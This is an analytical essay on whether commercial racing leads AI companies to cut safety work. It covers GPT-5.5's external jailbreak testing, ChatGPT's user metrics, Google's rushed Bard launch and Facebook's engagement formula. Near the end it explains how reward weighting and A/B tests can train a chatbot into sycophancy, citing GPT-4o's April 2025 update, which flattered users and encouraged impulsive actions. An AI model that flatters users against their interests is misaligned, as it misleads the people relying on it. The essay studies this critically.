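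OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI had also hired outside experts to attack the system, and the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that they had found and verified. This result is reassuring about known attacks but is weaker evidence about new ones, which the institute might have found if it had been able to examine the final version.

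In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He acknowledged that the new safeguards might well be strong, and that OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts, but he objected that the company could decide for itself whether the checks had been good enough.

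It isn't clear that competition caused the gap. The fault was technical, and Anthropic had kept Mythos, its comparable model, from the public, so OpenAI was not rushing to match a general release of that model. But OpenAI could have fixed the fault and waited for the institute to try again. The first attack took six hours to develop, so another attempt might have delayed the launch by days rather than months. OpenAI's choice not to wait is evidence that the launch date mattered more to it than completing this check, whatever the reason for the date. OpenAI disclosed the failed check in its own system card, so the documents were not the problem here.

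### How the developers reply

OpenAI's main answer to the Financial Times was that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Its later figures support one part of this argument, that a company can do a great deal of automated testing in a few days. For GPT-5.6, a successor to GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Spread over 10,000 such chips, that work would take about three days.

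Outsiders can check whether automated tests work by attacking the finished model themselves. In the UK institute's partial check of this kind on GPT-5.5, a few experts found a serious weakness that OpenAI's earlier work had not fixed, so automation had not made human testers unnecessary. But they found it in six hours, so a short test can also be very effective.

Another dispute is over testing a model while engineers are still changing it. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final ones. Anyone with access to both versions could settle the dispute by running the same tests on each, but only the developer can grant that access. Changes made after testing can also benefit the public, as they may have with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI changed to fix a weakness that testers had found.

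Developers also argue that frequent small releases teach them more than rare large ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it wrote that it was eager to see people use the model in ways it "might not have expected." Zuckerberg made a similar case for small changes to Facebook in 2012. Outsiders can check whether a company repaired its product after a release, but not whether more testing would have taught it the same lesson earlier, because nobody can rerun a year with fewer launches. Facebook hired its additional reviewers after real killings appeared on the site and showed that it needed them.

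The companies' own rules also don't settle how much testing is enough. Heidecke's company said that no standard required the extra training used to bring out hidden abilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. One developer's hasty launch can then make the next one look acceptable, so standards can fall across the industry even if every company keeps its commitments.

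Short testing does not by itself prove worse safety. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards against certain malicious requests. It concluded that safeguards were improving, although the institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

Showing that haste made a model less safe requires identifying a danger that longer testing would have caught. The closest example is GPT-4, whose testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central. A team with the same methods and only a week would have missed them. OpenAI could run today's automated tests on GPT-4 and publish the results to show whether they would find such capabilities within days.

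## What user-growth records show and what they do not

A company gains most from launching early if its first users stay. The best-known estimate of how quickly people took up AI came from the Swiss bank UBS in February 2023. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after its launch, as Hu reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years. Analysts expected the launch to give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, which rivals believe in under the first premise. But fast growth doesn't prove that latecomers can't catch up. Whether they can depends on why users came and how easily they can leave.

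### How UBS made its estimate

UBS, not OpenAI, produced the number, using traffic estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics firm that did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it to confirm them. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, reported from the bank's note that the "users" were an estimated 123 million unique visitors in a month, up 116% on the month before. The times for TikTok and Instagram came from another firm, Sensor Tower, which tracks phone apps, while ChatGPT was still only a website.

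The number of unique visitors to a site can differ from the number of people who use it. Someone who opens the site on a laptop and a phone can count as two visitors, and a family sharing a computer can count as one. In a note beneath Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, Similarweb also warns that its data include extrapolations.

Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits* gives the total visits to OpenAI's whole website in January, which is more than five for each visitor in UBS's estimate. About 13 million people a day used ChatGPT that month, so the average visitor used it on only about three days. UBS's estimate is good evidence that a huge number of people tried ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they had come to rely on it. In June 2023 the site's traffic fell by 9.7% and its unique visitors by 5.7%, according to Similarweb figures in Fortune (2023).

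### Sign-ups, monthly users and weekly users

Suppose 400 people register for an app, and a different 100 of them open it each week for a month. The app has 400 registrations, 400 monthly users and 100 weekly users. If the same 100 people open it every week instead and the rest never return, the app still has 400 registrations and 100 weekly users, but only 100 monthly users. A company can choose whichever count looks best, and registrations never fall when people lose interest.

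OpenAI was reported to have reached a billion users three times in 2026, each time by a different measure. ChatGPT's phone app had a billion monthly users in May, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). On July 31 OpenAI announced a billion "active users", but AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that this covered all its products, including its programming tool Codex. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that the company confirmed a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone in August.

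The weekly user counts are the most consistent record of ChatGPT's growth, although they come from OpenAI and outsiders can't audit them. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the figures up to August 2026, and ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) gives the last figure.

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
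| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The weekly user count doubled three times in under two years, then took about ten months to grow by another quarter. PYMNTS, citing a report by The Information, says OpenAI reached one billion weekly users seven months later than it had projected, after a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition. The count jumped in September after OpenAI decided to lift message limits on ordinary text chats for free accounts. That may have helped, but one month's growth is hard to measure from a starting figure as vague as "over 1 billion."

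Google reported a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta had claimed more than a billion for its assistant the previous autumn. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that neither figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. Someone who opens both Gemini and ChatGPT once a month is included in Google's monthly total but missing from most of OpenAI's weekly counts.

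Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Facebook's figure counts monthly users and ChatGPT's counts weekly users, so ChatGPT's lead would be even larger if both were measured the same way. But Facebook started in 2004, when far fewer people had internet access and hardly anyone had a smartphone, so some of the difference in speed comes from the launch year rather than the product.

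### Two records that did not last

In July 2023 Threads, Meta's competitor to Twitter, passed 100 million sign-ups within five days, and *Meta's Twitter rival Threads surges to 100 million users faster than ChatGPT* reported that it had taken the record. ChatGPT had about a million users after five days, according to Bove's *The A.I. revolution is here* (2023). But people could sign in to Threads with an existing Instagram account, as DW's *Instagram Threads* (2023) notes, so Meta was moving an audience it already had. Zuckerberg called the growth "mostly organic demand" because Meta had not yet run many promotions, but Threads hardly needed them when it could draw on Instagram's users.

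Daily use of Threads on Android phones fell from 49 million people to 23.6 million between July 7 and July 14, according to Similarweb's estimates in Fortune (2023). Later that month, Zuckerberg confirmed to employees that more than half of the people who signed up had left. *Mark Zuckerberg is exploring ‘retention-driving hooks’ to keep Threads users engaged* (Morris, 2023) describes Meta's plans to win them back. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had cited the saying "make it work, make it great, make it grow" and admitted that his team "did things out of order", according to Business of Apps. He was talking about quality rather than harm, but critics complain about the same practice of putting growth first.

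OpenAI's video app Sora, launched at the end of September 2025, is a closer test because it came from an AI developer and worked partly like a social network. People could put themselves into short AI-generated videos and let others use their likeness. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says that Sora passed a million downloads in a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, so the claim is wrong if that is the comparison, but it may be right for ChatGPT's phone app, which came out months after the website.

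Sora's monthly downloads peaked at 3.2 million in November and fell to 1.2 million in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. Estimates of its user numbers vary widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app rose to about a million users, then dropped to around 500,000. Sensor Tower put it at 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). The Journal's figures may be daily or weekly counts, which would explain some of the gap.

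MacRumors attributes part of the decline to OpenAI's decision, after criticism of fake celebrity videos, to stop people from using a celebrity's likeness or voice without express consent. If that account is correct, the app lost users because of a safeguard added after launch, which gives any company chasing growth a reason to delay such safeguards.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explains that the app was using a lot of scarce computing power, and it was reportedly costing about $1 million a day. It shut on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. So Sora, the OpenAI product with the most obvious network effect, lost its audience within months, while ChatGPT, which people can easily use alone, kept growing.

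### What might keep people with one chatbot

Something other than an ordinary network effect would have to keep people using a chatbot, and default placement is one candidate. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine, which PYMNTS counts among Gemini's main advantages. Default placement clearly helps a latecomer find users, but it is less clear that it turns them into regular users. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that it had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. If that app was Gemini, which had 950 million monthly users by July, the average Gemini user opened it far less often than the average ChatGPT user opened ChatGPT. Threads also gained sign-ups from its link to Instagram faster than it gained regular users.

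ChatGPT grew without default placement. Wodecki reported that 64% of desktop visits in January 2023 were direct, meaning that people mostly typed the address or used a bookmark instead of following a link. Default placement therefore explains how Google caught up better than it explains how OpenAI got ahead.

Stored memory could also make it harder for users to leave. A chatbot with a record of a person's job, health and writing style gives better answers than one without it. But a person can try a second chatbot without deleting the first, and can paste the important details into it. People who leave Facebook can't move their friends to another network so easily. Memory probably matters most to heavy users who have spent months building it up. If it keeps them from leaving, they should leave much less often than new users, even after adjusting for the tendency of people who like a product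 to use it longer.

There is better evidence that people use AI out of habit. PYMNTS says its own research found that more than 60% of consumers begin daily planning, learning and shopping inside AI platforms. The figure seems high, and it covers AI in general, so it doesn't show loyalty to a particular company. OpenAI claims that people spend four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, which is stronger evidence if accurate. But ChatGPT's growth still slowed after people disliked GPT-5.

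User data comes closest to a real network effect. Hu noted that ChatGPT's growing use gave OpenAI feedback for training the chatbot's responses. In theory, more users produce a better model, which attracts more users. But this effect has not been strong enough to keep OpenAI's models in the lead. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in early 2024, when ChatGPT already had around 100 million weekly users, and the lead has changed often since. User data may still improve things the index doesn't measure, such as tone.

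The evidence on switching is patchy but mostly points to weak lock-in. According to PYMNTS, about 83% of AI users have tried ChatGPT, so most people who prefer a rival have probably tried both. That figure doesn't show how many use several chatbots in the same week, which only a study following the same people across products could measure. Businesses are easier to observe. AFP reported in July 2026 that many were moving to cheaper models to control costs, and that OpenAI had just cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. In the week after OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, weekly use of its Chinese competitor Kling rose by 4%.

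ChatGPT's growth currently looks like that of a popular product whose users can leave, but this may change because OpenAI is trying to build a platform. It introduced apps that run inside ChatGPT in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) counted four million developers who had built with its technology. A year later it was offering developers direct access to its 1.2 billion weekly users, ПРАЙМ reported. More users would attract more apps, which would attract more users, much as app makers once strengthened Facebook's position. If people come to depend on those apps, OpenAI will have a similar reason to Facebook's for protecting its lead.

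### What a large audience means for safety

Even without a network effect, growth increases the number of people who encounter any fault in a product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that October, so this was 1.2 million people a week. With 1.2 billion users, it would now be 1.8 million if the rate has not changed. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, which would now be 840,000 on the same assumption. OpenAI warns that the same person can fall into both groups, so adding the figures could count some people twice.

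These numbers are also less certain than they look, because even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1,000 out of every million users are planning suicide, and the detector finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the others, or about 600 people, it flags 1,500 in total. That is 0.15% of users, but 40% of those flagged are false alarms. The error rates in this example are invented, but OpenAI says that it tolerates some false positives to miss fewer real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

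Above all, the figures measure exposure, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many people in distress would use a service with a billion users even if it never made anyone worse. A conversation could persuade someone to call a crisis line, encourage a dangerous plan or make no difference. Telling these apart requires evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot, such as a comparison of similar people who do and don't use one. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. If the evidence supports the allegation, the case could show that the product caused harm, but not how often it does.

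The quality of the replies matters as much as the number of users. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the number of users then grew by half and nothing else changed, the total number of these replies would still be 47% lower than before the update. The same growth would have cancelled out a reduction of only one-third. A company adding users this quickly has to keep improving its safeguards just to stop the total from rising.

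The same announcement gives some support to the charge of shipping first and fixing later. OpenAI already tested how new models handled suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's public release, it said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests.

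## Google's emergency responses to Facebook and to ChatGPT

ChatGPT alarmed Google within weeks of its launch. Google had faced a similar emergency in 2011, when fear of Facebook led it to build the social network Google+. The two episodes let readers compare how the same company behaved in a growth race and, more than a decade later, in a release race.

### Google+ and the fear of Facebook

Google's earlier attempts at social networking had gone poorly. Tom's Hardware's *Google Staff's Bonuses Depend on Social Success* called Orkut "only mildly popular" and Buzz a "privacy fiasco". Fortune (2011) noted that Google employees were also leaving for Facebook in the hope of getting rich.

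Google co-founder Larry Page took over as chief executive in April 2011 and changed the bonus system in his first week. CIO's *Google CEO Page hones in on social networking* (2011) reports that he told employees in a memo that their bonuses could rise or fall by up to 25% depending on how well the company did in social products. Time's *The Facebook Fulcrum* reports that Google had previously adjusted bonuses for the company's overall performance. The new rule applied to everyone, so an engineer who worked on maps could get a smaller bonus because Google's social products did badly.

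Google launched Google+ later that year and used its other products to bring in users. Ron Amadeo described the results in Ars Technica's *Google dusts off the failed Google+ playbook to fight ChatGPT* (2023). Anyone who wanted a new Gmail address had to open a Google+ account. Google tied YouTube comments to Google+, and spam flooded the site. It also added "+1" buttons to its search engine. A rule requiring real names made it generally impossible to use Google's products anonymously, a serious problem for people with good reason to hide their identity, such as those avoiding a violent ex-partner.

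Google tried to create a network effect for Google+ by signing up people who had come for email or videos, but the accounts it gained had little activity. By 2018, 90% of visits to Google+ lasted less than five seconds, according to AppleInsider.

In October of that year, *Project Strobe* (Smith, 2018) announced that Google would close the consumer version of Google+. It also disclosed that a software fault, fixed in March, had let outside apps see data belonging to users' friends without the friends' permission. Google estimated that the fault could have affected up to 500,000 accounts and that up to 438 apps might have used the faulty connection. But it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, according to *Google shutting down Google+ for consumers*, a copy of its statement. The true number could therefore be higher if the fault was older than that.

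Google had kept quiet about the exposure for about seven months. It found the fault while Facebook was facing worldwide scrutiny over data harvested for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Guardian (2018) reports that Google noticed the resemblance to Facebook's case and chose not to disclose the exposure. In December 2018 Google announced a second fault that may have affected 52.5 million users, and moved the closure of Google+ forward from August to April 2019, according to Price (2018). Thacker (2018) wrote in *Expediting changes to Google+* that Google had found the second fault in routine testing and fixed it within a week.

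Neither fault is good evidence of a rushed launch. Google believed the first came from a later change to its code, and the second appeared seven years after Google+ opened. The months of silence are more damaging to Google, but a company in no hurry could also have stayed silent.

### Why Google held LaMDA back

When ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, Google already had a chatbot that could rival it, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times. That chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), had become famous that summer when a Google engineer wrongly claimed that it was sentient. Google had announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

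Some of Google's reasons for caution concerned the public, since chatbots mixed facts with made-up claims and could produce biased or hateful text. Others were commercial. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an ad. Google's executives also worried about taking traffic from the websites whose text a chatbot would summarize, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Five days after ChatGPT's launch, Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*, still thought that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had little to gain from rushing out a product that might damage trust or existing revenue.

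Caution was also good for Google's business before ChatGPT, so its restraint then is weak evidence of how much it valued safety. Its behavior afterwards is a better test. ChatGPT's release changed Google's commercial incentives almost immediately but did not make LaMDA more truthful. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later.

Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as chief executive, later said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot anyway, "maybe a few months down the line". *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he told an interviewer the product "still had a lot of issues at that time". If he is right, the race brought the launch forward by only a few months. Google's other founder was more critical in *Sergey Brin* (2025), saying that the company had "messed up" by underinvesting in AI and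 had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things.

### The code red

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022. Grant and Metz reported that Pichai reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. Moving safety staff in response to a rival could support the premise about cutting safety work, but Grant and Metz do not specify what these people did after the move, and some may have been checking the new products for harms.

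*Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that Google's priorities changed in nine days. Pichai relied on Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who considered the safety of new products. Jen Gennai, who led a group responsible for applying Google's AI principles, attended the meeting. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she told her staff that Walker had said to the council, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She said some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

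Google also planned to accept more risk. A presentation that the newspaper reviewed in January 2023 described a "Green Lane" for faster reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would take when releasing AI. Altman responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful. The following year, OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o, which was hard to reconcile with that promise.

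*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Gennai had already suggested lower standards in December. Google scored products in several categories before release. Engineers still had to reach 100% in some, including child safety, but Gennai told her group that 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. This is unusually direct evidence that a company was ready to relax a standard to release products faster, though Google did not intend to relax all of them. Gennai's remarks do not show what Bard scored.

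Fortune (2023) reported that Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, as an "experimental" service powered by LaMDA. In a sample answer in Google's own publicity, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Anyone who looked it up could have caught the error, so this was a failure of ordinary care rather than of specialized safety testing.

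By March, Google had ordered teams to add generative AI within months to every product with more than a billion users. Bloomberg first reported the order, and Amadeo based his comparison with Google+ on that report.

### The overridden warnings about Bard

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google had launched Bard despite warnings from its own staff. The reporters spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents. Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that read, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch."

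The formal review matters more than informal complaints, which are common before any launch. In March, two members of Gennai's group recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She also told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, because she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the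 teams working on it.

Gennai's account and her critics' are partly compatible. She defends leaving out the recommendation, and she could have added some risks while making others sound milder. They still disagree about whether she understated the danger. On either account, calling Bard an experiment took the decision away from the reviewers and left it to executives whom Pichai was pressing to move quickly. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of "experiments". Two years later, Google used the same label for Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its safety report after releasing the model.

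Google can reasonably argue that releasing Bard posed little risk. It opened Bard only to some users at first, and some employees considered it safer than competing chatbots. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine about six weeks earlier, so people could already get unreliable answers from a chatbot, and blocking Bard might have prevented little harm. But every developer except the first can argue that a rival's product is already available, and if all of them accept that argument, a rival's launch becomes a reason to ignore reviewers.

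The Bard case is better evidence than GPT-4o's week of testing for the premise that competition leads companies to cut safety work. At Google, reviewers formally advised against the launch, a manager left out their advice, and the pressure to launch came from a rival's success. OpenAI's testers complained about their deadline, but nobody established that a rival was the reason for it.

### How far the second response copied the first

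Shortly before Bard opened to the public, Amadeo argued that Google was returning to a "losing playbook". In both 2011 and 2022, he wrote, Google panicked at a competitor's rise, and its leaders ordered employees to build an imitation into everything. He called the 2011 effort "an abject failure". Current and former employees told Bloomberg that some workers' performance reviews would probably depend on adding generative AI to their products.

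Bloomberg's reporters made the same comparison in their own article, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The Decoder's *Ex-Googler says company's AI panic is like Google+ fiasco all over again* reports that Scott Jenson, a designer who worked at Google in both periods, also made it after leaving in 2024. He blamed a "stone cold panic" about falling behind and a fear of letting someone else get there first, according to Search Engine Land's *Ex-Googler*. Some of the people in charge were also the same. Google called in Page and Brin to help with its response to ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023).

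Amadeo wrongly lists Buzz among the results of Page's memo. Tom's Hardware was already calling Buzz a fiasco when it reported the memo in 2011, so Google had started pushing a social network on Gmail users before Page offered anyone a bonus for it.

Google's reactions to Facebook and ChatGPT were more alike than the threats themselves. Even heavy Facebook users still needed a search engine, but a good chatbot might replace one. Carpenter reported that Alphabet earned $149 billion from search and its other websites in 2021, so Google had more reason to be alarmed in 2022, and to take risks, than it had with Facebook. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that minds losing more will accept more danger to avoid it.

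Google's methods in the two cases were similar, as Amadeo argued, but he overstated the likeness. Page changed everyone's bonus by a fixed formula, while the reports from 2023 concerned only some employees' reviews. Google made people open Google+ accounts to use other services, but anyone could ignore Bard. Its later AI Overviews, which put machine-written answers above ordinary search results, came closer to forced integration. But AI answers don't need a network effect, so Google did not have to force people's friends to join. Slashdot's *Google Dusts Off the Failed Google+ Playbook To Fight ChatGPT* quotes an employee who complained that the company was "throwing spaghetti at the wall", which suggests that the hurry produced some unfocused work.

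The comparison is weakest on what Google brought to each race. In social networking, it had plenty of users but no record of their friendships to match Facebook's. In AI, its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models, including OpenAI's. It had also owned DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, since 2014. Amadeo acknowledged that Google had been a leader in AI for years and had kept much of its technology in the laboratory. This made its response to ChatGPT much more promising than its response to Facebook, because employees could release something they had already built instead of trying to catch up by copying a rival's product.

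Google closed Google+, but its Gemini app, which grew out of Bard, had 650 million monthly users by October 2025. Amadeo described Google's panic fairly well but wrongly expected Bard to end the way Google+ did.

### OpenAI's code red

On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier and added it to many of its products, including search, on the first day. In a memo to staff, Altman promised more resources for improving ChatGPT and said other projects, including advertising, would have to wait. He also said that a new reasoning model, due for release the following week, had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, as Goldman reported, citing The Information.

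Goldman does not report any change to OpenAI's safety testing, so the memo is evidence of competitive pressure but not of weaker review. The memo also shows that competition can delay a product that worries critics. ChatGPT's advertisements, over which Hitzig resigned the following February, might have arrived sooner without Gemini 3.

Google's recovery is evidence against the belief that the first company to launch wins. According to Communications Today, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email in March 2023 that whoever launched first in a new kind of technology would win in the long run. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. His argument for launching first depended on a prediction that proved too strong. Google launched after both OpenAI and Microsoft and still attracted hundreds of millions of users.

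By late 2026 Google was a strong second to OpenAI in chatbot users. Gemini's monthly users had grown by 54% in the ten months to August, but there were still fewer of them than ChatGPT's weekly users.

### Commercial recovery and weakened review

Some of the faults that Bard's reviewers feared appeared in Google's later products, so Gemini's success doesn't show that Google was right to override them. After the first Gemini model came out in December 2023, people complained about historically inaccurate images, and Google admitted that it had "missed the mark." AI Overviews became notorious for telling people to eat glue and rocks. That advice was dangerous in the same way as Bard's answers about flying and diving, and it appeared in Google's most important product. Yet Gemini kept gaining users, so the market penalty for these errors was too small to make up for weak review.

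The code red also changed things that had little to do with safety. Before it, Google's engineers often struggled to access the company's best models and experimented with competitors' models instead, a former employee told Bloomberg. Gaurav Nemade, who managed Google's chatbot work until 2020, said he saw "some positive changes" from the pressure. Better access and more staff could have helped Google catch up without anyone removing a recommendation from a risk review.

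The dates also make it unlikely that Bard's early release was decisive. Google opened Bard in March 2023 and was still struggling with embarrassing errors after the first Gemini model appeared that December. OpenAI declared its own emergency two years after that, in response to Gemini 3, a much better model. Delaying Bard for a few more months of work would probably have meant less attention for Google in 2023, but it seems unlikely to have prevented Gemini 3.

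## Whether chat products are being designed for engagement

Even without a strong network effect, a chatbot company can try to keep its users by making its product hard to stop using. Social networks did this by adjusting their products to raise engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. Critics suspect AI developers of doing the same.

Heavy use alone doesn't prove that a chat product is designed for engagement. A programmer who consults a chatbot forty times a day may be getting the help she wants. Design is engagement-driven when a company chooses a feature or training signal because it raises use, even against the interests that users would recognize on reflection. Proving this takes evidence of both the company's reasons and the effect on users. Outsiders have both kinds of evidence for Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed.

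### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interaction

Facebook's News Feed is a list of posts that software ranks for each user. During 2017 people commented, liked and reshared less, and they kept posting less about their own lives. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found that Facebook's staff feared users might eventually leave. In November the News Feed team adopted a new target, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The team had just over a month to turn the target into a formula, CNN's Rachel Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

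The team asked more than 69,000 users in five countries which responses they valued, and combined the answers with experiments on what made people post more. The early 2018 formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji and 30 for a substantial comment. It then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a substantial comment from a stranger earned 9 points. A comment needed only about five different words to count as substantial, so an insult could earn as many points as a condolence.

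Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice that would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. In tests that August, time spent fell, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Staff later credited the change with also increasing the time people spent looking at their feeds, according to Metz, so the drop may not have lasted.

That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were spreading best. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted negative comments, and that the problem extended far beyond BuzzFeed. Other staff found misinformation and violent content unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80%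 negative.

Some of these witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But it is harder to dismiss the company's own surveys from the summer of 2018, which had already found that many users thought their feeds had become worse.

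The most revealing evidence about Facebook's motives came in 2020. Staff had found that they could reduce false content by no longer boosting posts that Facebook's software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook made this change for civic and health topics that spring, and Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending it. Hagey and Horwitz reported that she told colleagues Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", may have begun as an honest attempt to measure what users valued, but it had become a reason to reject a fix. Facebook did not announce wider tests of a similar change for political posts until August 2021.

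### How a chatbot can drift the same way

A feed selects from posts that people have written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so optimizing it for approval can change what it says. The likely result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. This can happen even if no one at the company wants it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that makes it possible to design a chat product for engagement. Engineers first train a model on examples of good replies. They then have it write its own replies, score these with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, others reflect whether users liked it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

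In a hypothetical example, an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for two-fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Changing the weights can therefore teach a model to flatter even though nobody has added a reward for flattery.

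Before a launch, OpenAI also runs A/B tests. It gives a small number of users the new model and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how they use the product. If people enjoy flattery, the tests will favor a model that flatters them. The same bias then affects both the training and the tests that should catch mistakes in the training.

Memory and persona can add to the problem. A chatbot that remembers a user's opinions can agree with those opinions before the user repeats them. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. A persona that seems like a friend may also keep people talking after they have the answer they came for.

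### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

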